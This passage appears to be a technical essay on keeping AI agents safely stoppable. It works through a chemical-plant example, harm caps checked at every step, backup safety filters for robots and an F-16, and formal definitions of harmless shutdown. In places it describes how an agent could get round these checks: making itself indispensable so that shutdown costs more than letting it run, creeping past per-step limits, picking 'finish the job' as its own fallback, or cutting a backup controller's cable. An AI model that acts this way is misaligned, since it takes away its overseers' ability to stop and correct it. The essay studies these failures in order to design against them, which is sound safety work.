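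The check must be repeated at every state because it approves only one action at a time. With a cap of 20, it allows the launch because winding down a running plant does no harm. If the agent then proposes a noop, the check blocks it because the plant would explode and the fallback could not repair it. A single check at the start of the run would have allowed both steps.

The cap also limits leaks. It allows two leaks of 10 but not a third, however many reactions are running. This works only because G includes past harm. If the designer counted only future harm, each leak would drop out of the sum once it had happened, and the agent could leak at every step. But if all past harm counts, a storm that does damage of 15 uses up most of the agent's allowance, so the designer needs a record of which harm to count.

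The constraint gives the agent a reason to close the front door on its way to the store. Suppose the cap is 5, the broken vase counts as 10, and the fallback is to go back and close the door. The agent may open the door and stand beside it, but it cannot walk so far away that the wind would break the vase before it could return and close the door. It therefore has to close the door before leaving. Likewise, the driver may accelerate towards the red light only while the brakes can still stop the car in time.

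The same check applies to delegation. If the agent builds a maintenance robot that will cause twenty leaks and that the fallback cannot switch off, G is 200, so the rule forbids building it.

Simulations can also be much shorter with a fallback than with noops. An abandoned reaction may take 500 steps to explode, but the fallback returns the plant to idle in one step, and an idle plant stays idle. The model only has to look ahead to the end of the fallback, provided that the resting state is stable. An idle plant is not stable if it has a corroding tank that would burst a year later.

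### Small increases that add up

A similar limit, on how much each action may raise F, gives much weaker protection. Suppose the agent stores chemicals that need constant cooling, and each bucket adds 0.1 to the harm that would follow if the agent stopped. A limit of 0.1 per step allows every bucket. If the agent adds one bucket per step, F rises by the full 100 after 1,000 steps, which takes under 17 minutes at one step per second.

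With noops as the fallback, a cap of 20 would have stopped the agent at 200 buckets. Tightening the per-step limit to 0.01 only spreads the rise over 10,000 steps. Blocking any action whose stepwise penalty exceeds a threshold has the same problem, because with complete rollouts that penalty is the rise in F from a single action.

The per-step limit is also too strict in some cases. It blocks a task that raises F by 5 for one step and brings it back to 0 in the next, although the cap would allow it. A per-step limit may still be useful alongside a cap because it gives people time to notice that F is rising. If an operator checks the store every 50 steps, F can rise by at most 5 between visits.

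### Backup controllers in engineering

Control engineers already build systems this way. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is threatened. A safety filter checks the controller's commands before they reach the machine and changes them only when safety requires it.

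*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common structure of three such filters. Each needs a set of acceptable states, a backup policy, and a smaller resting set that is invariant, meaning that the backup policy never leaves it once there. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can reach the resting set from it within a fixed time without passing through an unacceptable state. The cap on G is the same idea, with "acceptable" defined as "total harm at most c".

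*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) shows how a robot can maintain the guarantee from one step to the next. The filter stores a sequence of commands that ends in a complete stop. If it finds a safe way to stop after the controller's next command, it lets the command through and stores the new stopping sequence. If it finds none, it applies the first command of the old sequence and keeps the rest for the following step.

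In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one where every available action ends in a crash. A filter with one fixed fallback forbids more than these states, because it also rules out states where that fallback would fail but another manoeuvre would avoid the crash. In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping in a live lane and pulling onto the shoulder carry very different risks, so the designer has to specify which stopped states are acceptable.

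### What earlier and later switching cost

Kim and colleagues compared the three filters in simulation. In one test, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second must drive down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 metres per second. The robot's fallback is to drive into a pocket in the side wall, the only refuge, and wait. In a second test, a car follows a clear motorway lane, and its fallback is to change to an empty lane further over. The figures are averages over five trials with different starting conditions.

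| Filter | When the fallback has to work | Hallway: commands left unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Motorway: commands left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | Immediately | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | After the next update | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | At some moment within a search window | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, which was safe but useless. On the motorway, they forced unnecessary lane changes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both filters assessing safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even if the ordinary controller would have stayed safe by carrying on. The gatekeeper filter looks for the latest moment when switching to the backup would still work, up to 10 seconds ahead in the hallway.

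The gain has a drawback for an AI agent that people may want to stop. With gatekeeper, the robot can be in a place where switching to the fallback now would end in a collision, although switching a few seconds later would not. This is safe if the ordinary controller keeps working for those seconds, but not if it has just crashed or an operator has pressed the stop button because its behaviour looks wrong. A designer who wants to be able to stop the robot immediately needs one of the stricter filters or a better fallback. In the hallway, adding a second pocket might help the robot more than improving the algorithm.

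Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a backup-based filter on a modified F-16 fighter. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter gradually mixed the fallback into the pilot's commands as the aircraft neared a limit. In fourteen tests over five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately flew toward altitude limits and the edge of a restricted airspace, and the filter kept the aircraft from crossing them.

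The g-force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The team had enforced that limit by clamping the command, and the real actuators responded differently from those in the model. The model also ignored wind and left out the equation for airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues propose extra limits to prevent that. The tests are still good evidence that the method can work on a fast, complicated machine. However, Singletary heads a company that develops this technology, and the tests involved a human pilot rather than an AI agent searching for gaps in the rule.

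An aircraft that turns away from a boundary can still run out of fuel before it gets home. To deal with this kind of problem, *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) adds the condition that, from every state along the route, the backup controller must be able to return the system to a chosen base set within a fixed time. For an aircraft, that set could be the runway, and for an agent in an office, it could be the point at which a person has taken over.

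### Formal definitions of harmless shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define harmless shutdown for an agent that acts, may then be asked to shut down, and decides whether to obey. They call the human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever stopping the agent would leave her better off than letting it continue.

A vigilant human and an obedient agent are not enough. Suppose the agent has launched a reaction, shutdown would now cost the human 100, and letting the agent carry on will cost her 50. She is right to leave it running, and she loses 50. The agent has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable. To close this loophole, Carey and Everitt require the agent to be cautious:

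$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

Here U measures how well things turn out for the human, S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down, and the average is over what might happen under the agent's policy π. U = 0 means a neutral outcome.

They prove that an obedient, cautious agent with a vigilant human is beneficial on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The overall average is therefore no lower than the average under shutdown, which is at least zero because the agent is cautious.

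This definition is weaker than a cap on harm in two ways. It averages over situations, so an agent can count as cautious even if stopping it would be disastrous in one situation out of ten. It also lets benefits offset harm. If the agent has delivered batches worth 150 to the owner and stopping it blows up the plant, the owner is still 50 ahead. Carey and Everitt note that one can treat every time step as a separate shutdown problem. Requiring caution at each step would bring the definition close to the repeated check.

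Caution also depends on the human's utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility and future-task rewards as substitutes that require less knowledge of what people value. In the plant example, these would also need inaction rollouts, because the future-task reward hardly changes when the agent starts a reaction.

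Several methods for making agents accept shutdown assume that stopping is harmless but don't ensure it. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward on shutdown, so that it neither seeks nor avoids being switched off. Carey and Everitt's result for this method requires shutdown to be harmless under every policy the agent could follow, and the launch violates that assumption.

Nayebi makes a similar assumption in his proofs about corrigible agents. His multi-round theorem requires shutdown to have a non-negative expected value in the starting state. An idle plant meets that condition, but the theorem does not require a running plant to meet it. In his one-round model, the low-impact term compares the agent's action with an imaginary no-op that leaves the world exactly as it was, so a running reaction would never explode in that comparison.

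Nayebi also tracks the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. No move may raise the expected reading above what a no-op would give. The designer assigns each action its own expected rise, which does not depend on the state, so a no-op counts as equally harmless before and after a launch. For an agent that avoids the listed failures over T rounds, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most

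$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$$

For λ = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, that upper limit is 0.9999. The paper correctly describes the probability as bounded away from 1, but a limit this high gives an operator little reassurance.

Another of his results, more useful here, is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, although one can check behaviour over a limited number of steps. The safe-stopping check mostly avoids this difficulty because it only has to predict where the next action leads and what a simple, fixed fallback does from there, not what a complicated agent will do in the long run.

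### Agents interrupted in mid-task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures how language-model agents cope when a user adds to a request, revises it or withdraws part of it midway through a task. Six models carried out long tasks on simulated websites where their actions had lasting effects. The researchers compared the interrupted runs with matched uninterrupted runs.

All six were still weak at handling interruptions. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted. This is a reason not to rely on the agent to clean up after a change of plan. But the interrupted agents kept running and had a chance to repair things, so the study does not measure how much harm remains when somebody stops an agent and nobody repairs anything.

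A web agent may have to move a customer to a later flight. If it cancels the old ticket first, a stop before it books the new one leaves the customer without a seat. If it books the new ticket first, a stop before it cancels the old one leaves the customer with two tickets, and the fallback can cancel one. Both orders reach the same result when nothing goes wrong, so comparing success rates would not distinguish them, but capping the harm from stopping would select the order that books first.

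To test whether an agent can always be stopped safely, a researcher could halt it after each action, run the fallback and score the state of the website. Databases offer a good fallback for some work because they can group changes into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all, but nobody can roll back an email that a customer has read.

### Naming the harm in advance

A cap on harm requires designers to list some of the outcomes the agent must avoid, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues generally prefer penalties, but they accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. This suggests using both. The cap can cover explosions, deaths and other outcomes that the designer can name, while a penalty with the same fallback as its baseline covers side effects that nobody listed, such as broken vases.

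The cap does not limit a harm that is missing from H, just as a filter for altitude and airspace did not protect the F-16's speed. The cap's level also matters. At the plant, a cap of 100 or more would allow the explosion, and a cap of 0 would forbid any repair that leaks even slightly.

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer has to choose between capping the average harm and capping the worst case. Suppose the wind-down fails 5% of the time and the plant then explodes. The expected harm from a running plant is 5, well under a cap of 20, so the launch passes. The next launch passes too, because the expected harm returns to 0 once the plant has wound down safely. Over twenty runs, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A cap on average harm applies to each run separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk across runs, just as a per-step limit doesn't limit the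 total harm across steps. To prevent this, the designer can cap the worst outcome possible under the model, or keep a running total of the risks the agent has taken.

The rule also needs an instruction for states that are already over the cap. At the plant whose waste heat replaced the residents' boilers, winding down would cause harm of 40. If the cap is 20, neither carrying on nor winding down passes the check. A filter that runs the fallback whenever the check fails would turn the heating off. The agent should instead keep the plant running and call for help, and the designer has to provide for that separately.

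### Work that is never safe to drop

With noops as the fallback, the constraint would forbid surgery, flying and most driving. A better fallback would allow some of this work. For example, a surgical robot's fallback could be to control the bleeding and hand over to a surgeon standing by. The check would then allow each cut only if the surgeon could still take over safely. The state would have to include whether the surgeon is present, so that the next cut fails the check if she leaves the room.

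At some points in an operation, the safest fallback is to finish, as when a surgeon has removed a patient's old heart valve and the patient needs the new one. The constraint can then hold at every step even though nobody can really stop the work, because "stop" now means "complete the procedure". A reviewer should therefore check how long the fallback takes and how much of the original task it includes, as well as how much harm it does.

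For the same reason, the agent should not choose its own fallback. If it could, it might always choose "finish the job". The check would then simulate the agent's own policy, and a reaction would look safe because the agent plans to tend it.

### When the agent itself has failed

In the table for the fallback baseline, the launch had a penalty of zero because the wind-down was assumed to always work. If the wind-down is a routine in the agent's own program, a crash that stops the agent also stops the wind-down. With the 1% chance of a halt at each step, the expected harm over fifty steps of tending is again about 40, and the rule penalizes none of it.

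*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safe stopping as recovery, which takes more than suppressing the current action. It warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. It also asks developers to report the backup's longest response delay and the sensors it depends on.

The fallback wind-down should be judged by how often it works just after the agent has failed, and ordinary tests can greatly overstate that rate. Suppose the wind-down works in 99 tests out of 100, but half of the agent's crashes come from power cuts that also disable the wind-down. If a failed wind-down causes harm of 100, the expected harm after a crash is about 50, whereas an estimate based on the tests would be 1. Testers need to cause the failures themselves, by cutting the power, feeding the agent false readings or freezing its program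 mid-run.

A simple remedy is to give the plant a separate controller, with its own sensors and battery, that winds the reaction down if the agent has sent no signal for one step. The model should include this controller as part of the plant, so that the check forbids the agent from cutting the controller's cable. An agent that has gone wrong may still send the signal, so the operator also needs a way to start the wind-down directly.

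With this controller, the plant winds itself down after a noop instead of exploding. Even the original one-step rule then penalizes a leak by 10, because it compares a leaking plant with a safe one. Where possible, engineers should build the fallback into the plant itself before refining the formula.
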